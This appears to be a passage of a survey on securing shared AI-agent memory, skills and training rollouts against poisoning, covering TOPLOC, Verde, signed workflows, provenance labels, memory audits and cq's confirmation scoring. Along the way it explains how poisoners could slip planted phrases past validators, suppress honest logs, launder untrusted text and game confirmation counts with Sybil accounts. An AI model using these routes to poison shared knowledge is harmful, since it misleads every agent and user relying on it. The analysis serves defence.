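A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the events it describes happened. Someone who invents a log can sign it like any other. A thief who has the key can sign too, and one party can create many keys to pose as many contributors. A log can also be accurate and validly signed even though the agent was obeying a hidden instruction when it took the recorded actions.

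Signatures also don't show whether any records were withheld. If a pool's operator withholds nine logs out of ten, the signature on the tenth is still valid. That matters because a biased selection of genuine records was enough to mislead most models in MemForm.

### TOPLOC: checking which model ran

Someone who lets strangers generate rollouts may want proof that they used the right model rather than a cheaper or altered one. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. Different models produce different activations. The last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model produces 4,096 of them for each token.

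1. The worker generates its text as usual. Every 32 tokens, it takes the activations of the last layer and keeps the 128 largest, with their positions.
2. It stores these 128 points as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all of them. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations of those 32 tokens.
3. A validator runs the stated model over the finished text and finds the 128 largest activations itself.
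4. The validator compares the two sets and accepts the text if they differ by less than fixed limits. In most of the tests, up to 38 of the 128 values could differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size.

The method needs some tolerance because processors round numbers slightly differently. Rounding affects large values least, so the worker keeps the largest. When Ong and colleagues varied the processors and software, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatches. A different model produced at least 125, and a secretly altered prompt at least 67, so the test classified every case correctly.

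Validation is also much faster than generation, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, report that it can be up to 100 times faster. They used TOPLOC while training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Trusted machines did the training, and anyone could contribute a machine to generate rollouts. Producing the proofs slowed generation by about 1%.

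But the proof shows that the stated model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a worker could generate the text with a small model, then run the large model on it to get the right activations. By the same reasoning, the worker could use text from any source, including a correct solution with a phrase planted in it.

Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added further checks. The validator checks the probability the model gives each token. In text the model generated itself, most tokens are likely ones, while text from a smaller model also contains a cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero. The text must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker that the model gives a probability above 0.1, so that workers can't save effort by cutting answers short. A worker also can't pick easy questions, because a seed calculated from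 its address, the training step and its number of submissions determines which ones it must answer.

These checks target workers who want to do less work, and a poisoner could probably get around them. A few planted words in a solution of several thousand tokens would barely change the overall probability distribution. As described, the seed fixes the questions but not the model's random choice of words, so a worker could still submit the longest of many correct attempts, as the attacker did in *Hail to the Thief*. Workers also report rewards, which must fall within set bounds, but that rule alone wouldn't catch a false reward within them.

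To save effort, validators can check a random sample of batches and penalise workers for invalid ones. Workers don't know which batches will be checked, so a high enough penalty makes cheating to save money unprofitable. Sampling is less effective against someone who needs only a few bad records. If validators check one batch in ten, three bad batches will all go unchecked 73% of the time.

Ong and colleagues also warn that slight fine-tuning of a model is much harder to detect than a switch to a different one. An attacker might therefore pass the check with a copy of the common model trained to have a hidden trait, relying on subliminal learning to spread it. The validator must also have the model's weights. That was easy in INTELLECT-2, where everyone ran the same model, but in a SAPO swarm each node trains its own.

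### Verde: repeating the computation exactly

Gensyn, the company that developed SAPO, has also worked on a stricter kind of proof, in which several providers carry out the same computation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a client who pays at least two providers to train or run a model. If the results agree, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole job:

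1. Each provider saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training, and sends the referee their hashes.
2. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ. The providers repeat the stretch of training just before it and save more checkpoints, until the referee has narrowed the dispute to a single training step.
3. Within that step, the providers send hashes for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
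4. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's specification. If they disagree about its input, the referee traces the input back to an earlier hash. If only the output differs, the referee carries out that one operation.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so even a client with a modest computer can act as referee. The client gets the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them agree on a wrong result, no dispute arises.

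The method works only if honest providers get bit-for-bit identical results, and ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Processors add numbers in different orders, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order but runs more slowly.

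| Task | Processor | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Running Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

At least two providers have to do the job, so the training run in the table that needs the least compute still takes about 3.3 times as much as an ordinary one. A cryptographic proof of the same computation takes far more, at least 10,000 times as much compute as the computation itself. This version of RepOps supports only one graphics processor per provider and 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs use many processors and usually lower precision.

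Exact repetition shows only that the same inputs give the same output, which is its main limitation against poisoned records. If the training data contain the false sum from *Hail to the Thief*, two honest providers will produce the same damaged model. If the contributor also publishes its random seed, repetition could prove that a model wrote a rollout word for word, which TOPLOC can't do. Repetition is less useful for logs of agents that work with websites and other outside services, which may respond differently the second time. A verifier could feed the recorded replies to the model and confirm that it would have acted as the log describes, but not that the replies were genuine.

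### Signed evidence for shared workflows

Signatures on the original records can also help protect what a system builds from them. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) applies this idea to workflows, which are plans with steps, dependencies and branches, distilled from many agents' logs. For example, an agent following a workflow for possible duplicate tickets could compare the accounts and orders, merge the tickets if both match, and otherwise ask for proof of identity.

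In the threat model, the attacker has broken into the repository that stores the workflows and can rewrite anything in it. The attacker may also control a minority of the agents that contribute logs. To invalidate a workflow, the attacker deletes, inserts, changes or reorders steps in a way that still looks sensible.

This greatly reduced the accuracy of three small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on questions about mathematics, programming and fact-checking. In the worst case, reordering steps cut LongChat-13B's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark from 83.53% to 10.37%. Average accuracy with altered workflows was 16.83%. Li and colleagues call changed and inserted steps the most damaging, but their published success rates are highest on average for deleted steps, at about 80%. They compared altered workflows with correct ones, so the results don't show whether an altered workflow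 is worse than none.

Their defence works as follows:

1. Each contributing agent signs its log before uploading it, and the repository accepts only logs with valid signatures.
2. The repository screens logs of the same task. It looks for outcomes that disagree with the rest and for logs whose embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning) are outliers. Agents that repeatedly submit suspicious logs lose influence.
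3. The repository builds a workflow from the remaining logs and records which operations in each log correspond to which step.
4. An agent that wants to use the workflow fetches several signed logs for each step it is about to take, and checks the signatures.
5. It compares the step with each log. The operations must have happened in an order that fits the workflow, and their inputs and outputs must fit the step. A language model also judges whether the log supports the step's description.
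6. The agent accepts the step only if it passes the fixed checks on order and execution, and if the share of logs that support it exceeds a threshold:

α = (logs that support the step) / (logs fetched for it) > α₀

With ten logs and a threshold of one half, at least six logs have to support the step. If an attacker deletes the step that compares accounts from the ticket workflow, the workflow no longer matches the signed logs, which still show agents comparing accounts before they merge.

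Fetching evidence for every branch would be slow, so the agent fetches it only for the steps up to the next branching point. Once it knows which branch applies, it fetches the evidence for that one. For example, an agent whose two tickets match never downloads logs about asking for proof of identity. Fetching evidence in stages cut checking time by 71% on average, although complex workflows still took up to 382 seconds, compared with up to 887 without staging. In a separate measurement of whole tasks, verification added about 14% to the time.

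Li and colleagues compared their defence with three others. The table gives averages over their five test sets.

| Method | Altered workflows detected | Correct workflows accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | 79.97% | 85.4% |
| Language model judges the workflow | 47.0% | 63.6% |
| Comparing the outcomes of similar workflows | 38.5% | 44.8% |
| Comparing embeddings of workflows | 33.2% | 35.7% |

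The last two methods are weak baselines because both did worse than chance, flagging correct workflows more often than altered ones. The judge was only slightly better than chance. Signed logs clearly help, but they missed a fifth of the altered workflows, and their false alarms would be a problem in practice. If 1% of workflows were altered, agents would reject about 18 correct ones for each altered one they caught.

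Detection improved a good deal as the number of logs rose from one to ten, then levelled off because further logs mostly resembled those the agent already had. With few logs, deleted and changed steps were easier to detect than inserted and reordered ones.

### An honest majority, safe keys and small models

If the repository's operator were trustworthy when it published a workflow, it could sign the finished workflow, and agents would detect every later change with almost no extra work. Comparing workflows with logs is worthwhile only if the operator might also be compromised, so this defence should be judged by how well it works in that case.

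Li and colleagues assume that honest agents supply most of the logs behind every workflow. But an agent sees only the logs that the repository sends, and the attacker controls the repository. The attacker could delete the honest logs and keep those from its own agents, including logs that the screening had rejected. An agent could then see mostly dishonest logs even if most contributors were honest. All the signatures would still be valid, and the published procedure doesn't seem to give an agent a way to tell what is missing.

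The screening may not be very effective either. On a test set with 90% valid logs and 10% bad ones, it reached an average accuracy of 92.78%. If accuracy here means the share of logs classified correctly, accepting every log would have scored 90%.

The defence also requires that nobody can forge a signature or steal a key. It compares a workflow only with the logs it was built from, so it can detect changes to the workflow but not faults in the logs. In PoisonedEvolution, three records from an ordinary contributor were enough to get a harmful instruction into a skill. If a system built a workflow from such records, they would be valid signed evidence for the harmful step, which would pass if the repository sent mostly those records.

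All the verifying models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a comparison of three of them, average detection ranged from 73.6% to 77.5%. The highest figure was for Qwen3-8B, the default verifier in the main experiments, where its reported average was 79.97%. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. A stronger verifier might detect more, and a stronger agent might notice that its workflow makes no sense. The verifier's published instructions list the four kinds of alteration the attacker used, so the results may not hold for other kinds. Li and colleagues name attackers who adapt over time as an open problem.

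### Labels that survive rewriting

When a system turns records into a lesson, it writes new text that the original signatures don't cover and that might not even resemble its source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes three ways it happens. An agent can summarise an untrusted web page in its own words, so the result looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool can repeat text that an attacker gave it. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

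Louck's defence limits what a memory may authorise according to its origin:

1. When the agent saves something, a separate program called the monitor labels it by the channel it came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The wording has no influence on the label.
2. Anything derived from untrusted material is also untrusted, including summaries and the output of tools that received such material.
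3. Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, the monitor checks whether the decisive value, such as the payee's account, came from untrusted memory. If it did, the action goes ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves that exact action.
4. The monitor records every decision in a log in which later changes are detectable.

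The main test covered eight models. Success means that the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what a memory derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking untrusted data within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% |

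The agent could still carry out every legitimate action that trusted sources confirmed. The check took about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for a judge model. Louck also recreated MemoryGraft's planted successes for these agents, and the planted successes led to the attacker's action in 41% of runs without a defence and in none with it.

The zeros follow almost directly from the rule, because the monitor refuses any action whose decisive value comes from unconfirmed, untrusted memory. The tests mainly confirm that the program applies the rule and does not interfere with legitimate work. Louck implemented the competing defences as simple rules, so their results apply to types of defence, not to particular products.

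Confirming a record through several sources depends on correct labels and independent sources. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations reduced this to zero. Two sources that belong to the same organisation or draw on the same data should count as one.

Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope, and the rule would only partly protect against poisoned experience. An operator could label every stranger's record as untrusted, which would stop a record from supplying a false payee. But a bad lesson often leaves out a precaution instead of supplying a value. For example, an agent might learn to merge tickets without comparing accounts. The ticket numbers would still come from the support desk's own alert, so under Louck's rule the monitor would find no untrusted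 value and would probably allow the merge.

### Do the records support the lesson?

Knowing which records influenced a lesson doesn't establish that they support it. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) study whether memories follow from the history that was available when an agent wrote them. Their method, DerivAudit, breaks each memory into the claims that must all be true for the memory to be true. For example, "the user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved to Boston, that the user had a new job, and that the job led to the move.

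DerivAudit checked 400 memories that language models had written from long conversations. Each memory cited the passages it was based on. DerivAudit first compared the memory with those passages alone, then again with up to twelve more that a search had retrieved from earlier in the same history.

The cited passages were insufficient to support 42.5% of memories in one dataset and 51.0% in the other. The wider history supplied the missing support for about 60% of these. A checker that looks only at citations would therefore reject many good memories because their citations are incomplete. Between 17% and 21% of all memories remained unsupported. One of them recorded that a person was already building a sports academy, when she only hoped to found one.

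Liu and Zhao then tested whether language models could make the same distinction when deciding what to store. The table gives the share of 78 unsupported memories that each model wrongly accepted.

| Verifier | Citations only | With wider history | With wider history and a check of each requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
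| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

All three models accepted most unsupported memories, and two of them did worse when given more history. Liu and Zhao explain that an unsupported combination of facts can look convincing when each fact is plausible and they come from different places. Asking for more thorough checks can also make models reject more valid memories. When the researchers added four true details for the verifier to confirm, without changing the memory, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

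Repeated rewriting makes the problem worse. Among memories written by Gemma, the share with a changed time reference rose from 8.4% to 69.7% after four rounds of rewriting. Other factors also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. A system that keeps revising its skills could similarly lose a condition such as "only if the accounts match", even if every source record is genuine.

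These memories are facts about people, and a lesson about how to do a task would be harder to audit. A lesson is useful because it goes beyond the cases in the records, so a strict audit would reject nearly all lessons, while a lenient one might accept SkillPoison's rule to always renumber rows. The audit also doesn't check whether the history is genuine, so if someone invented the logs, a lesson could follow from them and still be false.

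### An authentic confirmation of a cancelled booking

A record can also be true when an agent writes it but become wrong later. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel confirmation. If someone cancels the booking, the confirmation is still authentic and traceable to the hotel, but a traveller who relies on it will have no room.

In a longer version of the example, one agent in a team plans a trip and then leaves for a while. The hotel cancels, a colleague books another, and the train's departure moves from 9:00 to 9:30. When the first agent returns, its notes still contain the old hotel, the old train time and a recommendation to arrange an 8:00 pickup at the old hotel. The hotel and train time are easy to correct because later records replace them directly. No record marks the pickup as wrong, so the agent has to work out that it depended on the hotel and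 the train.

TRACE, a system for agents that return after an absence, compares an agent's old memories with everything that changed while it was away. It uses one model call to look for later events that might undermine a memory and another to check each suspected conflict. A memory must then pass separate tests of whether the agent is allowed to use it, whether it is still valid, whether it applies to the current task and whether its source is on record.

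In one test, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of outdated information. Changes were harder to handle when no record stated them. On a benchmark of such changes, TRACE's accuracy was 52.3% with Qwen, 54.4% with DeepSeek and 88.8% with Gemini, 18 to 28 percentage points above the best alternative in the main comparison. TRACE had no consistent advantage when later records explicitly replaced old ones. Xiong and colleagues assume that sources are recorded honestly and don't claim that the system resists poisoning.

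Shared experience can go out of date in the same way. If the payment service from *cq*'s example starts returning proper error codes, the note about its misleading success code will be wrong, but the note's signature will still be valid. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 43.3% as absences grew longer, even though it had a record of what happened during them. An agent that finds a year-old note in a public pool usually has no record of what has happened since.

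## Who vouches for received experience

The signature on the payment service note still proves where the note came from after the service has changed, but someone has to decide whether agents may still act on it. Vouching for a record means taking responsibility for whether its lesson is good, so that others may rely on it, and having something to lose if it isn't.

Whoever vouches for a record also needs a way to withdraw that approval. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), current defences typically check a memory entry when an agent writes it and don't reassess it later. Under that arrangement, an old approval counts as much as a recent one.

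### Five candidates

The contributor knows the most about what happened in the run but little about the situations in which strangers will use the lesson. A poisoner would also vouch for its own record. In *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, the design draft for Mozilla.ai's cq, Wilson (2026) proposes that contributors should not be liable for what agents do with their notes. He compares them to people who answer questions on Stack Overflow, who aren't liable when someone copies their code into a system that fails. This is the project's own position, and the draft doesn't report that any court has endorsed it. Few organisations would contribute without such protection, but it leaves a contributor with little to lose except its reputation.

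The pool's operator sees every submission and every account, so it can notice that one account supplies half the notes about a product, but it rarely sees the runs themselves. If the pool gets a bad reputation, the operator loses users.

Other agents can try the lesson and report whether it seemed to work on their own tasks, but they usually lose nothing by being wrong. Nobody can fine or sue an agent, so Wilson holds the organisations and people who deploy agents accountable.

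A human reviewer can judge whether a note looks correct, safe and general enough to share. Wilson concedes that this review gives a note legitimacy but doesn't verify the observation behind it, because reviewers can't reproduce the conditions in which the agent was working. That seems too pessimistic for simple notes, since a reviewer with a test account could send the payment service too many requests and look at the reply. But such a test would take much longer than reading the note, and just reading a million notes at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours.

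The receiver knows the task at hand, and a bad lesson harms it or its user. It can refuse a record for itself but not for other agents. It may also be unable to check everything it receives. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) models an agent that inherits memories and can verify only some of them. Each memory links to the source it came from, and the link stays correct even after a newer source replaces the original. The agent discovers the replacement only if it checks that memory.

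| Candidate | What it can know | What it can lose | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | What happened in its own run | Reputation, or a deposit if the pool requires one | Depends on the pool's terms |
| Operator | Patterns across accounts and submissions | Users | The pool's copy |
| Other agents | Whether the lesson seemed to work for them | Usually nothing | Nothing, though they can report a fault |
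| Human reviewer | Whether the record looks sound | Standing as a reviewer | Approval, if the pool allows a second review |
| Receiver | The task at hand | Whatever the bad lesson costs | Only its own use of the record |

No one listed in the table both saw the run and knows the task the lesson will affect. A pool therefore has to combine several partial judgements, and cq is a fairly detailed attempt to do so.

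### How cq handles a lesson

In cq, agents share knowledge units, which are short notes with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action. A unit's life goes roughly like this:

1. An agent finds something that would save others time and proposes a unit, with at least one tag for its subject. The unit starts with a confidence score of 0.5.
2. If the agent uses a shared store, a human reviews the unit before other agents can retrieve it.
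3. An agent that finds the unit helpful can confirm it, which adds 0.1 to the score. An agent that finds a problem can flag it as stale, incorrect or a duplicate, which subtracts 0.15. The score stays between 0 and 1.
4. If the lesson seems useful to everyone, its owner can nominate it for a public commons. Reviewers there accept it, reject it or merge it with similar nominations. The owner's copy stays in use whatever they decide.

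Units are stored in three tiers: on one machine, in an organisation's shared store, or in the public commons. The organisation's reviewers are supposed to remove internal details before a unit leaves the shared store.

Most of this exists, but the public commons has barely begun. According to Mozilla.ai's announcement, its hosted service, *cq exchange*, gives users free access to the commons and a private namespace where they can accept or reject what their own agents propose. At launch, Mozilla.ai's staff chose everything in the commons. Outsiders could not yet nominate units, and Mozilla.ai said it was still building the process for community contributions.

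The project's motto in the original *cq* announcement is "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." So far, though, a person has to approve a unit before other agents can use it. This is probably wise for a young system, because an attacker's lesson could do its damage while agents were still finding out whether to trust it.

The design document, *Architecture*, lists several safeguards against poisoning:

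- Anomaly detection looks for accounts that contribute an unusual amount.
- Confirmations have to come from varied sources.
- Humans review units before they move up a tier.
- Automatic filters look for private data, prompt injection and bias towards a vendor, and the system warns agents about disputed or ageing units when they search.

An outside review, also titled *cq*, found that in the early code the commons, the identity layer, the filters and the fuller trust model were still only planned. The commons has since opened, but the published format still seems to lack varied confirmation.

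According to *Architecture*, three agents from three independent organisations should count for more than 800 agents from two. Under the constants in *Schema*, the technical reference for version 0.3.1, the 800 agents count for more. Three confirmations raise a new unit's score to 0.8, and five or more raise it to the maximum of 1. A request to confirm a unit contains only the unit's ID. Agents need a key to confirm anything on a shared store, so a server could work out which account sent each request, but the format has no field for the number of organisations or the kinds of model behind a score. A server could add its own weighting.

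The constants also tolerate a lot of failure. If a share f of reports are flags, the score tends to rise as long as

0.1(1 − f) > 0.15f

which holds whenever f is below 40%. A unit that one in five reporting agents finds wrong would settle at an average of about 0.9. In the other direction, four flags are enough to take a new unit from 0.5 to zero, so someone with four accounts could bury a good lesson unless the operator intervened.

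### Taking a lesson back

In cq, Wilson's draft terms let a contributor withdraw the licence to use a unit inside an organisation's store, but the licence for the public commons is irrevocable. A contributor who notices a mistake in the commons can flag the unit, as anyone can, or propose a replacement. The format lets a store mark the old unit as superseded.

Wilson also plans for organisations to get a notice when the commons flags or replaces a unit they contributed to. They then decide for themselves whether their own copies are still right, because a workaround may be obsolete for most users but still necessary for a company that runs an old version. The plan provides no notice to agents that have already read the unit and built something on it. *Architecture* adds expiry, lowering confidence in a unit if nobody has confirmed it for 90 days. However, the published format has no field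 for such a policy, only for the date of the last confirmation.

*Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a beta product, released in August, that lets a team's agents read from one shared store. New items are private until someone shares them, owners can limit an item to certain people or a single agent, and teams review skills before sharing them. Tencent's documentation also covers ownership, versions and status. But Kerner found no description of how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or how to settle a contradiction between two agents' memories. A team could presumably publish a corrected version by hand, though it would still have to find out which agents had acted on the old one.

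### The argument from many confirmations

cq's motto relies on an argument that sounds almost too obvious to examine. Many agents tried the lesson and say it works, so it is probably reliable. The conclusion follows only if

- the confirmers are distinct parties,
- their evidence is independent,
- they test the property that matters, and
- they gain nothing by confirming.

When all four hold, a few confirmations are very strong evidence. Suppose a lesson is as likely to be good as bad, and an agent confirms a good lesson 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. The odds that the lesson is good start at 1 to 1, and each independent confirmation triples them. Five independent confirmations raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If all five trace back to one source, they count as one confirmation, so the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

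A receiver seldom knows which of these cases applies. The table's last column assumes a 10% chance that all the confirmations share a source. In every row, all agents that tried the lesson confirmed it.

| Confirmations | Independent | One source | 10% chance of one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 75% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 75% | 93.1% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 75% | 75.9% |

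The last column rises and then falls. Each honest, independent agent would fail to confirm even a good lesson 10% of the time, so 50 of them would all confirm it only about once in 200 cases. When all 50 do agree, a common source is the more likely explanation. A few failed attempts among the confirmations can therefore be reassuring, but a pool that shows only a total hides them.

### One party behind many accounts

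An attacker can defeat the argument by confirming its own lesson from several accounts. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in his 2002 paper "The Sybil Attack". He showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. He also showed that if a network admits any newcomer that q existing members vouch for, q colluding members can admit as many false identities as they like.

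A network can make identities harder to obtain, for example by having every participant solve a computing problem at the same moment. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass for 50 participants. A central authority works better, and cq exchange in effect relies on two, because users sign in with a GitHub or Google account. However, creating extra accounts is only a minor inconvenience. The project also plans credentials that link each agent to the organisation that runs it.

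Trust graphs offer a reply that doesn't require anyone to count identities. In EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, each participant divides its trust among others according to its experience with them. Trust then flows through the network:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t lists each participant's share of all trust, C records how participants divide their trust, p is a list of participants trusted in advance, and a is the fraction of trust that returns to that list in each round. Suppose a is 20%, honest participants mistakenly give 5% of their trust to an attacker's accounts, and those accounts trust only each other. The attacker ends up with one sixth of all trust, however many accounts it has. Without the list, the attacker's accounts would gradually gain all the trust.

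Somebody has to choose the starting list, so this approach still relies on an authority, although each receiver can choose its own list and calculate trust from its own point of view. An attacker can also earn real trust by supplying fifty useful notes before a bad one. *Architecture* deals with this by giving units from respected contributors the same review as any others. Wilson's plan is more exposed because it would let experienced contributors become reviewers to cope with volume, and a patient attacker could work towards that position. A reviewer would lose the privilege if agents often flagged units that reviewer had approved, but the attacker might need only one bad approval.

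### Different accounts, same evidence

Five honest agents run by five companies can still have only one piece of evidence between them, if all five read the same blog post. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, call this false corroboration. They study statements that an agent makes about itself or its user. They represent the agent's memory as a graph that connects each item to whatever it came from, and follow the connections back to the original sources, or roots. Two items u and v, with sets of recognised roots Rᵤ and Rᵥ, count as independent only if

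Rᵤ ≠ ∅, Rᵥ ≠ ∅ and Rᵤ ∩ Rᵥ = ∅

Two notes pass this test if the original sources of both are known and they have none in common. Notes that paraphrase the same post fail, however different they look. An agent that sent its own requests to the payment service has a separate source, so its note would pass.

He and Yu ran their rules on 24 cases they had written by hand. The rules blocked all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones. A simpler system that only attached a source tag to each item let through 18 of the 19. The test used no language model, so it shows that the program follows its rules but not how well an agent would extract the sources from ordinary text.

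The definition also has gaps that matter for shared experience. Two false accounts can supply two separate roots. Two copies of the same model can make the same mistake about the same tool without having read anything in common, so *Architecture* proposes showing receivers which model families confirmed a unit. Agents also often lose track of roots. Research from Microsoft on agent networks found that information can pass through chains of unaware agents, which makes the source of an attack hard to trace from any one agent's position.

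A more basic problem with confirmation through use is that an agent normally confirms a cq unit after reading and following it, so its behaviour isn't independent of the unit. The test may still catch some errors, since agents would notice if a false note about status codes made programs fail. But if an agent merges two tickets on a unit's advice and nobody complains, that is very little evidence that the advice was right. For skill-writing systems, Chen and colleagues suggest recording which version of a skill guided each run and testing what agents do without the skill.

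Agents that discovered the lesson on their own, before reading it, would provide much better evidence for it, but each would have spent the time that the pool was supposed to save. Requiring much of that evidence would therefore defeat the pool's purpose. The pool could still collect it with little extra work at the start, when several agents are likely to hit a new problem before any of them has shared a solution.

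### What a confirmation tests

In Wilson's account, agents confirm a unit when it has resolved their problem. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but it misses several ways a lesson can be bad. Agents that don't notice the harm would honestly confirm SkillPoison's rule about renumbering rows if their task needed it, or a lesson that solves their problem but also sends data to a stranger. However many agents confirm such a lesson, it still hasn't been tested for harm.

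The lesson can also change after agents have confirmed it. In an example Wilson uses to show the system working well, a financial company's agents find that an internal service needs a timeout of 15 seconds during batch processing, although its documentation says five. Twelve agents in four teams confirm this. Before nominating the lesson for the commons, an agent removes the company's details, and the lesson becomes that internal services doing batch work may need three times their documented timeout. None of the twelve agents had tested this general rule, and the "three times" comes from a single service. The new wording is cautious and advises readers to check their own timeouts, but a count of twelve confirmations beside it would be misleading. A system should reset the count when it broadens a lesson.

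Merging nominations carries the same risk but is more likely to succeed. In another of Wilson's examples, three organisations separately find that payment services send the same message twice, and a reviewer combines their notes into a general rule to check for duplicates. Here the three independent cases do support the wider rule.

A pool could make confirmations more informative by asking confirmers what they were doing, which software version they used and what they checked afterwards. It could also count the agents that retrieved a lesson but gave no feedback. Twelve confirmations from 15 uses and twelve from 15,000 are very different evidence, and cq's published format doesn't distinguish them.

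### Rewards for confirming

Confirmers may have their own reasons to praise a lesson. A software company gains if agents learn to use its product. In cq's design, confirmations also raise the reputation of whoever proposed the unit, so two contributors could raise each other's reputations by confirming each other's work.

Some systems ask contributors for a deposit, which they forfeit if the contribution turns out to be bad. This gives people who vouch for a record something to lose and makes each false identity cost money. Wilson calls the weakness of deposits "pay to pollute", because a rich company can write them off as a marketing expense. With a deposit of $10, an attacker with six accounts risks $60 to put a lesson in front of thousands of agents.

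The deposit could drive away honest contributors more than attackers. Whoever decides which contributions were bad will make mistakes. The strictest judge model in the tests on poisoned rollouts rejected about 96% of attempts with an inserted phrase and 25% of honest solutions. If such a judge decided who forfeits $10, an attacker would lose $9.60 per record on average, and an honest contributor about $2.50. The honest contributor's smaller loss could still be the stronger deterrent, because the attacker expects a return on the money and the honest contributor usually doesn't.

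Wilson would therefore give deposits less weight than independent confirmation and human review. He also suggests making it cheap to confirm existing knowledge and expensive to introduce new claims. This would discourage a flood of junk, but it would also make it easier for someone with many accounts to confirm their own claims.

### The provenance-diversity gate

Chen and colleagues piloted a rule, the provenance-diversity gate, meant to ensure both that different parties confirm a pattern and that their evidence is independent. Before a system writes a pattern into a skill, the gate requires support from at least three users in three separate clusters, which are groups of accounts or records that seem to belong together. It rejects a pattern if one party supplies most of the support, and it penalises records whose text overlaps heavily.

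They tested the gate on PoisonedEvolution, in the setting where three poisoned records out of thirty had succeeded in all 25 trials. With the gate, the harmful behaviour never reached the skill. However, all the poisoned records in each trial came from one cluster, which the rule forbids, so the result mainly confirms that the gate works as designed. They also assumed that the system already knew which records supported the same pattern.

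The gate accepted the one legitimate pattern it was tested on, which had support from five varied sessions. One case is far too few to estimate how many good lessons the gate would reject. Rare lessons would be the most affected. If only one user's agent has met a fault in an obscure program, the gate holds back its note until two other users' agents have met the same fault, when the note could have helped those users.

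Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated Sybil identities could imitate diversity. An attacker would need three accounts that look unrelated and three differently worded records, which is more work than the original attack but still feasible. The gate is still worth having, because it forces the attacker to create accounts and records that an operator can look for. A refusal also only delays an honest contributor, whereas a forfeited deposit costs them money.

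### Labelling another agent's work

If nobody can convincingly vouch for a record, a system can at least tell the receiver so. The best-known figures on this come from the summary of *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a conference talk by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, which builds tools for agents. Argha describes labeling stored text with a warning that another agent wrote it and it may be out of date. In controlled tests, the warning reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

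The summary doesn't name the models, give the number of trials or define contamination, so it is hard to know how far the result applies. Taken at face value, the effect is large for a sentence or two of text, but far too weak to rely on for anything dangerous. If three agents read a bad record and each has a 33.3% chance of contamination, the chance that at least one is contaminated is about 70%. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* (2026) calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems right.

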